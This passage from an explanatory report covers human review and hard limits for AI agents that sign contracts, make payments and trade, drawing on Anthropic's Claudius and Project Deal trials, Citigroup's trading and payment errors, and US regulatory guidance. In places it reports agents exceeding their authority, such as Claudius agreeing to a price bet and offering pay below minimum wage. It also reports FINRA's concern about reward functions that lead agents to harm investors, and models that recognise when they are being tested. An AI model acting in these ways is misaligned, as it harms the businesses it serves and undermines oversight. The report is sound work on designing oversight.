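The AI supervisor was a weak check in other ways too. It approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks it shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. A fixed procedure worked better. Claudius had to check prices and delivery times before replying to a customer, which made them more realistic. A person had to make every purchase because Claudius had no access to a payment system, but that wouldn't have stopped it from agreeing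 to a contract.

A spending limit would not have stopped the $260 contract, but the last row of the retailer's authority table would have, because a bet on prices is not one of the commitments the agent may make. The same row covers Claudius's offer to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage.

### Agents that negotiate with each other

When both sides use agents, a contract can be a bad deal even if it is lawful and clearly worded. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a trial from December 2025 in which agents for 69 employees bought and sold the employees' belongings. The agents made 186 real deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without anyone approving them beforehand. One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic notes that it doesn't think agents should work this way outside an experiment.

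The researchers also ran three other versions of the market, in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, some employees had Claude Opus 4.5 as their agent and others had the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On average across all four versions, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku, to the same buyer. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect.

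The employees didn't notice the difference, rating Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. A professional buyer might have a better sense of prices than these colleagues, who were selling ping-pong balls and used bikes, but a reviewer who sees only one contract has little to compare it with. The retailer should show buyers what it paid for similar goods and check each quarter whether its agent gets worse prices than its staff do.

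### Reviewing the contract or the playbook

Suppose 700 of the retailer's contracts fall inside the playbook each year, and a lawyer's review costs $60 per contract, or $42,000 in total. If the lawyer catches 60% of bad contracts and each one accepted loses the retailer $40,000, the review is worth paying for only if the AI check would leave at least two bad contracts among the 700. Published accuracy figures are not nearly good enough to show that it would leave fewer. The retailer could start automatic acceptance with contracts on its own template, where ordinary software can confirm that the supplier hasn't changed a word. It can add negotiated terms later, as its records show that the AI check works for them.

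A lawyer who checked each contract against the playbook would not catch a mistake in the playbook itself. If a badly chosen renewal term commits the retailer to an unwanted extra year in one contract out of 20, at $4,000 each time, the retailer would lose $140,000 across the 700 contracts. Having two lawyers each spend 50 hours a year on the playbook would cost only $6,000. They should work separately at first and test the rules on past contracts that led to disputes. They should also write a deliberately bad clause for each rule and confirm that the software flags it, as Malik and colleagues did.

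Even careful work of that kind can't cover everything. Two clauses may be acceptable separately but harmful together, such as a one-year renewal and a supplier's right to raise prices at any time. A supplier may be close to bankruptcy, or a proposal may be as unexpected as the onions. Only someone who reads the whole contract is likely to notice such problems. The retailer should therefore put most of its lawyers' routine effort into the playbook and the departures from it, but also have a lawyer read in full one in 20 of the automatically accepted contracts, chosen at random. Reading this sample would cost about $2,100 a year.

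The retailer should also record which version of the playbook it used for each contract. If a rule turns out to be wrong, the retailer can't rewrite signed contracts on its own, but it can use these records to find the affected ones and give notice before they renew.

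## Review of payments and trades

After signing a contract, the retailer has to pay the supplier's invoices. A payment can leave its bank account in seconds, and if the money goes to the wrong place, the retailer has to either persuade the recipient to return it or sue. Banks faced this risk long before anyone used AI agents, and they rely mainly on approval by a second person and on limits that software enforces. Two mistakes at Citigroup, neither involving an AI agent, are good evidence that approval can fail where a simple limit would have worked.

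### Maker-checker and approval by amount

Under maker-checker, the person who enters a payment (the maker) and the person who releases it (the checker) have separate logins, and the software blocks the maker from releasing the payment. The checker compares the entry with the original documents, such as the invoice, then releases it or sends it back. A checker who corrects an entry becomes its maker, so someone else must check the correction.

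The maker-checker rule works well against theft, because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. It is weaker against honest mistakes. A checker may only confirm that the maker filled in the form in the usual way, and if both misunderstand the form, the payment goes through.

An AI agent needs its own login that can enter payments but not release them. Even then, a company can unknowingly break the rule that no one person may control both steps. If a clerk tells the agent to pay an invoice and then approves the payment it enters, the records show the agent as the maker and the clerk as the checker, although the clerk controlled both. The company should therefore bar anyone who requests a payment from approving it.

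Companies commonly require more senior approval as the amount rises. For payments that its agent proposes, the retailer might use these limits:

| Amount | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Up to $10,000 | An accounts clerk |
| Over $10,000, up to $50,000 | The finance manager |
| Over $50,000, up to $100,000 | The finance manager and the finance director, separately |
| Over $100,000 | Nobody, because software blocks it and staff make the payment without the agent |

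Requiring senior approval for larger payments directs senior people's time to the payments with the most at stake. But the amount is a poor guide to how likely a mistake is. A $9,000 payment to a new account deserves more attention than $60,000 in rent to the same landlord as last month. Senior approvers also tend to know less about the details. A finance director, for example, rarely knows whether a delivery arrived. As with refunds, the limits have to apply to the total over a week or a month.

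### The Revlon payment

In August 2020 Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, which meant passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders. It intended to pay some of them about $8 million in interest but wired nearly $1 billion of its own money, according to Choate's *Federal Appeals Court Rules Citibank Entitled to Recover $500M Erroneous Payment*. This was the interest plus the entire loan, which wasn't due until 2023.

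Jesse Furman, the judge who tried the resulting lawsuit, described how it happened. The easiest way to make the interest payment in Citibank's software was to enter it as a repayment of the whole loan, then redirect the principal to an internal account so that it never left the bank. Redirecting the principal required filling in three fields. A contractor in India filled in only one, a second contractor checked the entry, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave final approval. All three people believed one field was enough.

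The software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but this was little help because the $8 million in interest was going to leave anyway.

A third reviewer with the same training would probably have approved this payment too, because everyone misunderstood the form. A more useful check would have been to compare the payment with the amount that should leave the bank that day. That amount was about $8 million, and the entry would send out more than 100 times as much.

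Software can make that comparison before every payment. It needs to take the expected amount from a separate source, such as the interest calculation, because a figure copied from the payment form would contain the same error.

Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for its money back. Some lenders returned about $385 million, but others refused and kept more than $500 million. In February 2021 Furman ruled that they could keep it under New York's *discharge for value* doctrine, which lets a creditor treat a debt as paid if it receives the money it is owed without notice that the payment is a mistake.

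An appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022, as Mayer Brown's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win in $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) reports. The court reasoned that Revlon's debt wasn't yet due and that the transfer was unusual enough to alert the lenders to an error.

Citibank therefore won, but only after two years, and partly because the loan was not yet due when the bank paid it. A retailer that pays a stranger by mistake has a fairly clear claim to the money. Its claim may be weaker if its agent pays a debt that is already due, such as a supplier's invoice that the finance manager had decided to hold back.

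### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading business meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed the value into the field for the number of units. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, according to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), which explains why it fined the firm.

The order-entry software responded with a single pop-up containing 711 warnings. Only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, so reading all the warnings would have taken about 40 screens. The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* explains that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which no trader can override. The other 646 were soft blocks, which the software let the trader override without looking through them.

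A second pop-up then showed that the remaining orders totaled about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the $58 million the trader had intended to sell. The trader clicked "OK". Showing reviewers the right number helps less if they are used to clicking "OK". Asking the trader to type in the expected total would have been a stronger check, because software could have compared it with the actual total.

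Software stopped most of the order:

| What happened | Value of shares |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped orders in the order-entry software | $248 billion |
| The trading program blocked seven orders on arrival | About $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended 242 orders during trading | $163 billion |
| The trading program sold shares | $1.4 billion |

The trading program was spreading the sale over the whole day, which limited the damage further. The trader cancelled the rest of the order at 9:10 a.m., 14 minutes after placing it. By then a major index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%, and the mistake cost Citigroup $48 million.

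Citigroup's London desk lacked the limit that mattered most, a hard limit on the total value of a basket, which the New York desk had had since 2013. London did limit each order within a basket to $2 billion, but the 349 orders averaged about $1.3 billion, so a typical one could pass. If the trader had entered the same basket correctly, the average order would have been about $166,000, and the limit was about 12,000 times that amount.

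Live monitoring didn't stop the order either. The team that usually watched such trades had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the mistake because staff were on leave. That desk didn't escalate any of 284 alerts about the basket. A separate control team's system filtered out all but eight of the alerts, and the team emailed the desk about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The FCA also found that Citigroup had loosened a control on live orders when markets became volatile early in the COVID pandemic and hadn't reviewed it since. It fined the firm £27.8 million, partly for breaking a UK rule that requires trading firms to have systems to prevent erroneous orders.

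An AI agent could also put a number in the wrong field, and soft warnings would protect the company even less, because the agent could dismiss all 646 in a moment. If an action triggers a warning that the agent could dismiss, the retailer's harness should block the action and send it to a person. It should also combine warnings with the same cause into one question, such as whether an order 7,000 times the usual size is correct, so that the person doesn't face the same long list as the trader.

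### The US market access rule

US brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange must check them first, including orders they pass on for customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted this requirement in November 2010 as the market access rule, formally Rule 15c3-5. The brokers' software must block an order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself instead of relying on a customer's software, and its chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule.

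The duty is the same whether a person, a simple program or an AI agent produced the order. The rule requires reasonably designed controls but sets no amounts for limits. A broker can therefore have every limit the rule requires and still set some too high to be useful, as Citigroup did in London.

The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, a trading firm. On August 1, 2012, after a faulty software update, Knight sent more than 4 million orders to the market in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost more than $460 million. Before trading opened that morning, its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, and nobody acted on them. The SEC found that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving its system with those coming in. Such a comparison would have exposed the fault quickly, just as comparing expected and actual amounts would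 have exposed Citibank's.

Knight was sending about 1,500 orders a second, far too many for anyone to approve individually. With automated trading, people have to approve the strategy and the limits beforehand, and software then has to enforce the limits.

A retailer that lets an agent buy euros to pay its European suppliers could have its finance director approve a plan for the month. Software would cap each purchase at $50,000 and each day's total at $150,000, reject any price more than 1% above the market rate, and stop the agent if it made more than three purchases in an hour.

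These caps can be looser than those on payments, because a mistaken trade usually loses only part of its value. Citigroup's $48 million loss was about 3.4% of the value of the shares it sold. If the retailer's agent bought $150,000 of euros by mistake and the retailer sold them after a 2% fall, the retailer would lose $3,000. If the agent paid the same amount to a fraudster, the retailer could lose all of it.

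### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

Recent US publications about AI agents in finance are mostly guidance, which, unlike the SEC's rule, doesn't bind firms. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the most detailed one, for bank examiners, on November 4, 2026, in its *Super Intelligence* (2026).

AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people. The OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything US law already called artificial intelligence, along with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The OCC's term comes from an executive order published in October. Under this definition, a bank's ordinary customer service chatbot counts as super intelligence. So does the software that helped the OCC prepare the framework. A person then reviewed, edited and approved the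 framework.

The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an agent's failure or misuse increase, with less weight given to how advanced the technology is. The OCC notes that a simple, rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. This supports sorting actions by the harm a mistake would do, which would put the software behind Citigroup's basket order in a high-risk class even though it would not be considered intelligent.

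Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes two forms of human oversight in the framework. A human "in the loop" approves an action beforehand, while one "on the loop" monitors the system and has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. The choice between them may depend on the action's consequences, how easily it can be reversed, how autonomous the system is and how many cases it handles.

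The words "practical ability" rule out much of what companies might call monitoring, such as a notice that arrives after an instant payment has gone through. The number of cases is harder to weigh, because a bank with a million payments a day can't have people approve them all, but a single fault can also do more damage at that scale. The bank would have to rely more on hard limits and reserve human approval for the payments that could do the most harm.

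The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. The relevant factors include the effects on customers, the possible financial loss, whether anyone can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are and how wide the agent's permissions are. Another is how much of a decision the bank has transferred from a person to the system. For four invented uses at a bank, these factors might lead to the following:

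| What the agent does | What a mistake could do | Reasonable oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises the day's payments for staff | Mislead a colleague, who can check the records | The reader checks anything important |
| Refunds bank fees of up to $50 | Cause many small losses | A daily cap and a sample check |
| Recommends whether to release payments that may be fraudulent | Lead staff to release a bad payment | A person decides each case from the evidence |
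| Sends wire transfers for business customers | Lose a large sum for good | Approval before each transfer, with hard limits |

The framework also covers what to measure once an agent is in use. Average performance can hide rare events that could do serious harm, so a bank may monitor both.

The OCC's framework for bank examiners sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners should adjust their work to the bank's size and the importance of each use of AI. The OCC still expects banks to operate safely and obey the law, and a bank that knows what examiners may ask about will probably prepare for it.

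In PYMNTS's *What Banks Can Do to Prepare for OCC Scrutiny of AI* (2026), the lawyer Alexander D. Boyd advises banks to start by documenting what their AI tools may do, which customer data they can reach and who can shut them down. Boyd thinks this is especially important for agents that can change account records or carry out transactions. The retailer's list of what its agent can do covers part of this, but it should also name who can shut the agent down.

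### Other US guidance

Before the framework appeared, US regulators had updated their guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or that a bank misuses. The OCC (2026) announced the update on April 17, in coordination with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Its *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) withdrew the 2011 OCC guidance on model risk, among other documents.

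According to a footnote in the OCC's November framework, the new guidance's principles apply to models that are neither generative nor agentic, which leaves out the systems that raise most of the questions about approval. Suppose a bank uses a conventional statistical model to score each payment for fraud, and an agent built on a language model to read the score and decide whether to hold the payment. The guidance covers the scoring model, but the November framework is more relevant to the agent. The bank should still test the model and the agent together, because a sound score offers no protection if the agent misreads it.

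The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the April guidance also leaves open who governs machines that act without a request. It suggests testing whether a bank could immediately name the one person, not a committee or department, accountable for each agent in a critical process. This seems a good test for the retailer too. At Citigroup, three teams had some part in watching the trade, but the trader who had made the mistake was the one who stopped it.

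Brokers get their main guidance from FINRA, which oversees them. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by FINRA executive Ruppert, lists risks from FINRA's 2026 oversight report. Agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, or take so many steps that nobody can easily trace a result. They may also lack the specialist knowledge that a financial task needs.

Another of these risks is a poorly designed reward function. FINRA is concerned that it could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors, firms or markets. For example, a trading agent rewarded for completing orders might accept bad prices to complete them. An invoice agent rewarded for paying on time might learn not to raise doubts about a supplier, because each doubt delays a payment. Both agents would be following their reward functions as written. A limit on the price of a trade, or a required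 check on a supplier's bank details, protects the firm regardless of what the agent learned to maximise.

Ruppert reports that firms are beginning to explore several types of agent, including some that develop trading strategies and carry out trades. The post creates no new requirements, but FINRA's existing rules and US securities law apply to whatever these agents do. The legal position of the main documents is as follows:

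| Document | Who it applies to | Binding? | Main point for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC market access rule | US brokers with direct access to an exchange | Yes | Software must check every order first |
| UK rule on trading systems | UK trading firms | Yes | Systems must prevent erroneous orders |
| April 2026 model risk guidance | US banks | No | Leaves out generative and agentic AI |
| OCC's November 2026 framework | OCC examiners | No | Controls may depend on the consequences of failure |
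| Ruppert's post for FINRA | US brokerage firms | No, but existing rules apply | Lists risks, including bad reward functions |

The only documents in the table that specifically address AI aren't binding. This matters less for trading, because under the binding rules an order has to pass the same checks whatever produced it. The table has no equivalent rule for payments by an ordinary company such as the retailer, so the retailer has to set its own limits.

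### When a consumer's agent pays

Some agents buy things for individuals. The shop and the card company receive card details from a program and can't easily tell whether the customer agreed to the purchase. If the customer disputes it later, both sides may lack good evidence.

A *signed payment mandate*, a digital record that the customer signs with a cryptographic key, can provide evidence of what the customer allows. A shop or bank can check the signature, and changing even one digit of the amount makes it invalid. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 organisations, described two main kinds. A customer who is present signs a mandate for the exact basket and price, while one who will be absent signs conditions in advance, such as "a kettle for under $50, before Friday".

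The mandate for an exact basket works like an approval gate, because the customer approves every detail of one purchase. Conditions signed in advance approve a whole class of purchases, so the customer relies on having written them well. If the conditions don't specify the plug, an agent can buy a $49 kettle with the wrong one and still comply with its mandate. A signature also doesn't prove that the customer read the mandate. Someone whose agent asks for ten signatures a day may well sign as carelessly as some programmers approve commands.

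A spending cap limits the cost of such mistakes. In April 2025 Mastercard and Visa each announced a scheme that gives an agent a substitute for the customer's card number, and the card company can restrict how the substitute is used. Like the retailer's limits on refunds, a cap should cover a period as well as each purchase, since an agent that repeated a $50 mistake ten times a day would spend $15,000 in 30 days.

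Products can also ask the customer to confirm a purchase. When OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it had trained the model to ask before buying anything and to refuse bank transfers. In Instant Checkout, which OpenAI released that September, customers confirmed the order, delivery and payment details themselves. Instant Checkout is the safer design if the software can't place an order without the customer's confirmation.

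Companies can also use mandates internally. When the retailer's finance manager approves a payment, the software can record the exact amount, invoice and bank account, and have the manager sign that record. The payment system would then refuse any payment that differs from the signed record.

### One $40,000 supplier payment

Suppose a supplier sends the retailer an invoice for 100 washing machines at $400 each, due in 12 days. A buyer approved the order last month, and the machines have arrived. The agent reads the invoice and proposes a payment of $40,000, but the bank account on the invoice isn't the one in the retailer's records. The payment then has to pass these gates:

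| Gate | What happens | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent enters the payment but can't release it or edit bank details | An agent that pays by itself |
| Matching | Software compares the invoice with the order, the delivery record and past payments | Paying for missing goods, or paying twice |
| Bank details | Software holds the payment while a clerk phones the supplier | Paying a fraudster |
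| Hard limits | Software checks this payment and the day's total | An extra zero, or a fault that repeats |
| Approval | The finance manager decides | Problems that no rule covers |
| Release | The payment system compares the payment with the signed approval | Changes after approval |
| Reconciliation | Staff compare the bank statement with the approvals the next morning | Further losses from a mistake that got through |

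The invoice passes the matching gate, since the retailer ordered 100 machines, received 100 and hasn't paid yet. The new bank account is more worrying, because sending a genuine-looking invoice with a different account number is a common fraud. The clerk phones the supplier on the number in the retailer's records, since a fraudster would have put a false one on the invoice. The supplier confirms that it has changed banks, so the clerk updates the record, and a second clerk checks the new account number before the change takes effect.

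If the call costs $15 and exposes 80% of frauds, it pays for itself when more than about one in 2,100 such changes is fraudulent, so with $40,000 at stake the retailer should phone every time. For the $340 refund to a new card, the same call was worthwhile only if the chance of fraud was above 5.5%.

The software then applies the hard limits. The payment is below the $100,000 ceiling, and the day's total stays below the $250,000 cap. The retailer also sets a smaller ceiling for each supplier, slightly above the largest genuine payment of the past year. For this supplier, it is $60,000. If the agent had added a zero, both ceilings would have stopped the $400,000 payment. If it had typed $49,000, neither would have stopped the payment, but the amount wouldn't have matched the invoice.

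The finance manager can approve the payment because he or she didn't order the machines. Before seeing the agent's proposal, the manager opens the order and the delivery record and writes down whom the retailer should pay and how much. Software then compares the manager's answer with the proposal. At Citibank, an approver who had to write down how much money should leave the bank would have written about $8 million.

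The manager may also know something that isn't in the documents. For example, if the supplier promised a discount by telephone because of a late delivery, the manager should send the proposed payment back instead of correcting the amount, so that someone else can check the new figure.

Once the manager has signed, the retailer schedules the payment for the due date. Anyone in the finance department can cancel it until then, so the retailer has up to 12 days to undo a mistake easily. Few safeguards take less effort, but the retailer loses this one if it pays early or approves the invoice at the last minute.

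The retailer should appoint a deputy with the same authority to approve payments when the finance manager is on holiday, and keep a payment on hold if the deputy is away too, even if it is about to become late. For a single payment, waiting may cost more than review saves. With an error rate of 0.5% and a catch rate of 60%, the manager's review prevents an expected loss of $120, while waiting costs $400 if the supplier charges a 1% late fee. But if the retailer made a habit of paying without approval, a fraudster could send invoices when the manager is away, and the error rate on those days would no longer be 0.5%.

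On the due date, the payment system checks that the account, amount and invoice match those the manager signed for, then pays. The next morning, a clerk who had no part in the payment compares the bank statement with the signed approvals. If any payment has no matching approval, the clerk phones the bank immediately to try to recall it, and the finance manager suspends the agent's login until staff know what happened.

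## Measuring whether review works and when to loosen it

After a few months, the retailer will have records of thousands of reviews. Its managers need to use them to find out whether the reviewers catch mistakes and whether the agent has become reliable enough to need fewer reviews. Counting approvals and rejections isn't enough, because the counts don't show which approved actions were mistakes.

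### What to record

For each proposed action, the retailer should keep the exact details, the documents the reviewer opened, the decision and its reason, the time it took, and the version of the model. It should add what later happened to the order or the money. Most of the figures it can draw from these records have both a good and a bad explanation:

| What the records show | Good explanation | Bad explanation | How to find out |
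|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer rejections | The agent improved | Reviewers stopped reading, or mistakes got harder to spot | Plant test cases |
| Less time per decision | Reviewers know the suppliers better | They skip checks | See which documents they opened |
| Few reversals of approved actions | Few mistakes | Nobody looked again | Have a second person review a sample |
| Fewer complaints | Few mistakes | Customers gave up | Sample customers who didn't complain |
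| Few errors found later | Few mistakes | The errors haven't surfaced yet | Compare actions of the same age |

An error found later should count against the month the agent acted. If a bad delivery clause takes six months to do harm, the latest six months of contracts will always look better than they are.

A high approval rate is especially ambiguous. Suppose buyers review 1,000 supplier orders and approve 98.7% of them, rejecting 13. They may have stopped three of five wrong orders (60%) and let through two, at a cost of $10,000, or stopped three of 20 (15%) and let through 17, at a cost of $85,000. In both cases, the other ten rejected orders were sound. Rechecking the 13 rejections would reveal those ten false blocks, but it wouldn't show how many wrong orders the buyers had approved.

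### Planted test cases

The most direct way to estimate the catch rate is to deliberately show reviewers wrong proposals and count how many they stop. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers did this with a dangerous command that could not run. The retailer's harness must likewise discard a planted proposal even if the reviewer approves it, and keep any message about it from reaching a supplier.

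A good planted case is a copy of a real contract with one realistic fault, such as a liability limit cut from 12 months' payments to three. Obvious faults would make the reviewers look better than they are. Past mistakes are a useful source of faults to plant, but they may be easier to spot than mistakes nobody has found.

If the retailer's lawyers stop 12 of 20 planted cases, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 39% to 78%. That interval is wide, but it may be enough, because at an error rate of 0.5%, contract review pays for itself if the catch rate is above 30%. Reviewing the 20 cases would cost $1,200 in lawyers' time, plus the work of writing them.

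Planting one wrong proposal among every 50 real contracts would make wrong proposals about five times as common as usual. Reviewers who see more mistakes may pay more attention, which helps while the planting continues but could make the estimate too high for periods without planted cases.

The retailer should tell its reviewers that planted cases exist, but not when to expect them. It shouldn't judge a reviewer on a handful of results, because a lawyer who stops only two of five planted cases may just have been unlucky, and one who fears the test will reject too many sound contracts.

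### Blind second reviews

Planted cases cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of. To find others, a second reviewer can check a random sample of proposals against the original documents, without seeing the first reviewer's decisions. Suppose a second buyer finds 15 wrong orders in such a sample, and the first buyer had stopped nine of them. The first buyer's catch rate is then about 60%. If the first buyer stopped 12 wrong orders in the whole sample, the sample probably contained 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. The two buyers found 18 different wrong orders between them, so about two got past both.

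This calculation assumes that mistakes one reviewer finds hard to catch are no harder than usual for the other. We can check this against Anthropic's experiment, where the true number of dangerous commands is known. The testers caught 14.6% of the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but 13.6% of all dangerous commands. The method would therefore have estimated 978 dangerous commands instead of the true 1,053. Two lawyers who trained on the same playbook may share more blind spots than a person and a program do, which would make the error larger.

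Second reviews work better for orders than for contracts. If a second lawyer read one contract change in five for a year, the retailer would pay about $43,800 for 730 reviews, and the sample would contain fewer than four wrong contracts. Planted cases are a better way to measure the catch rate for contracts.

A medical pilot in Utah illustrates why the sample has to be random. Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions in the pilot, and so far a physician has reviewed every request. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended. In the other cases they asked for more information, and a second physician looked at the request. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

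Only renewals that the first physicians objected to got a second review, so that review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. It also can't show how many bad renewals the first physicians approved. To estimate the share of bad renewals they caught, someone would have to re-examine a random sample of the 91% they approved. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review.

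### Correcting for missed errors

Dividing the number of errors that reviewers stopped by their catch rate gives an estimate of how many there were. Suppose buyers review 2,000 orders and stop two wrong ones. If their catch rate is 13.6%, about 15 orders were wrong (2 ÷ 0.136), and about 13 of those went through.

The uncorrected error rate is 0.1%, below the 0.33% needed for order review to pay for itself at a 60% catch rate. A manager who relied on it would waive review. But the corrected rate is about 0.74%, at which unreviewed orders would lose the retailer an average of $37 each. Review by these buyers isn't worthwhile either, because it costs $10 per order and prevents only $5 of losses. The retailer needs better reviews or a tighter spending limit. The corrected rate is also uncertain because it is based on a count of only two, and chance alone means the true number of errors could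 be anywhere from two to about 53.

### How many clean actions are enough

Now suppose reviewers have found no errors at all. The error rate could still be above zero, and a simple calculation gives a limit on how high it might plausibly be. If the agent's error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance that n actions contain no error is (1 − p)^n. The limit is the value of p at which that chance is only 5%:

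(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*: after n actions with no error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, n actions in a row would be error-free less than 5% of the time.

Medical researchers use the rule for side effects they haven't seen. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, had a planned sample of 1,250 patients. If none of them had liver trouble, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000.

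When a study reports that nothing went wrong, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. The same questions are useful for AI systems. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* notes that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident in about the first three months. This is reassuring only to the extent that patients and physicians would have noticed an incident and reported it.

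The retailer's $60 contract review catches 60% of errors and stops paying for itself when the error rate falls below 0.25%. To show that the rate is that low, the retailer needs 3 ÷ 0.0025 = 1,200 actions without an error, which takes 120 days at ten a day.

That assumes staff find every error. If they find only 60%, the rule limits the rate of errors they find, which is 0.6 × p. The retailer then needs 3 ÷ (0.6 × 0.0025) = 2,000 clean actions. The same calculation for each class, leaving false blocks aside, gives:

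| Class of action | Error rate at which review stops paying | Clean actions needed if staff find every error | Clean actions needed if they find 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 2.5% | 120 (under a day) | 200 (under a day) |
| Supplier orders | 0.33% | 900 (10 days) | 1,500 (17 days) |
| Contract changes and large payments | 0.25% | 1,200 (120 days) | 2,000 (200 days) |

Wrong refunds usually come to light much sooner than bad contracts, so the retailer could have its answer on refunds in about a week. For contracts, where the most is at stake, even 200 days is optimistic.

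When errors are found only if a reviewer catches them, the number of clean actions needed to justify dropping review is 3 × L ÷ c, where L is the loss from a mistake and c is the cost of a review. The reviewer's catch rate doesn't affect this number, because a weaker reviewer provides weaker evidence but is also less worth paying for. With a 13.6% catch rate, 2,000 clean contracts would show only that the error rate is below about 1.1%. That is low enough to justify dropping that review, but not low enough to trust the agent.

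If a mistake on a type of contract would lose the retailer $400,000, the formula requires 20,000 clean actions. At ten a day, that takes more than five years, so the retailer should plan on reviewing such contracts permanently.

A good agent can also fail this test. One with a true error rate of 0.1% has only about a 30% chance of handling 1,200 contracts without a mistake. If staff find one error, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the retailer needs about 1,900 contracts instead of 1,200. The retailer should decide before the trial how many actions to count and how many errors to allow, because a manager who keeps extending the trial until the figures look good may eventually get a good result by luck.

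### When a clean record stops applying

The rule of three assumes that future cases will resemble past ones and that errors are independent. If half of the 1,200 contracts came from one supplier's template, the sample is much weaker evidence than 1,200 varied contracts would be.

The first assumption fails most often because the model is updated. If the developer releases a new version every four months and the retailer processes ten contracts a day, each version handles about 1,200 contracts before it is replaced, so none reaches 2,000. The retailer can keep the old version for as long as the developer offers it. It can also test a new version on past contracts for which lawyers have already established the right answers, and get through 1,200 of them in a day. This can quickly expose a bad version, but a pass is weaker evidence that a version is good, because some models recognise when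 they are being tested and past contracts don't contain new kinds of clause.

New customers and suppliers also need their own evidence. The rule applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for age and gender groups in drug trials. If only 60 of the retailer's 1,200 clean contracts were with overseas suppliers, the upper bound for those contracts is 5%, which is far too high to waive review.

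Fraudsters are a harder problem because they respond to what the retailer does. Once they work out that nobody reviews invoices below a certain amount, they will send invoices just below it. A clean record from when staff reviewed every invoice is very little help in predicting how many of these invoices will arrive. For payments that could attract fraud, the retailer should keep its fixed checks, such as phoning a supplier about new bank details, however good the agent's record is.

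### Loosening in stages

A low error rate alone doesn't justify giving an agent more freedom. Zhu and Cai propose widening what an agent may do only where there is also evidence that someone will detect its failures and can recover from them safely. The retailer can gather that evidence by starting with cases where a mistake would do the least harm.

Suppose four of the ten daily contract changes could each lose at most $10,000. These need 3 × $10,000 ÷ $60 = 500 clean actions, which take 125 days. The retailer could then proceed as follows, while its lawyers go on approving every larger change:

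| Stage | How small contract changes are handled | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A lawyer approves each one | 500 with no error found, and at least 12 of 20 planted cases stopped |
| 2 | They run alone, and a lawyer reads a random half within two days | Another 500 with no error in the sample |
| 3 | They run alone, and a lawyer reads a random one in ten | No further loosening |

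How much to sample depends on how many errors the retailer can tolerate before it notices a problem. If staff read a share s of the actions and catch a share d of the errors they read, they find the first error after an average of 1 ÷ (s × d) errors, counting the one they find. In the second stage that is about 3.3 errors, or at most $33,000. In the third it is about 17, or $167,000. Reading one in 20 refunds would on average let through 33 wrong ones, worth under $7,000, which is tolerable. If each wrong contract loses $40,000, reading one in 20 would mean losing about $1.3 million, so such a small sample can only be a backup to other checks.

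The retailer should write down in advance which events will restore full review. These should include any single loss above a set amount, a second error in the sample, a new model version, new instructions or permissions, a new type of supplier, and signs that someone is testing the limits. One manager should be able to restore full review immediately, but loosening it should require two people and written evidence. Full review will sometimes be restored unnecessarily, but a few weeks of it at $240 a day costs less than one bad contract.

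After an incident, staff also need to look for the same fault in the actions that ran without review. Once they fix the agent, the count of clean actions restarts from zero, because the old record covers a version the retailer no longer uses.

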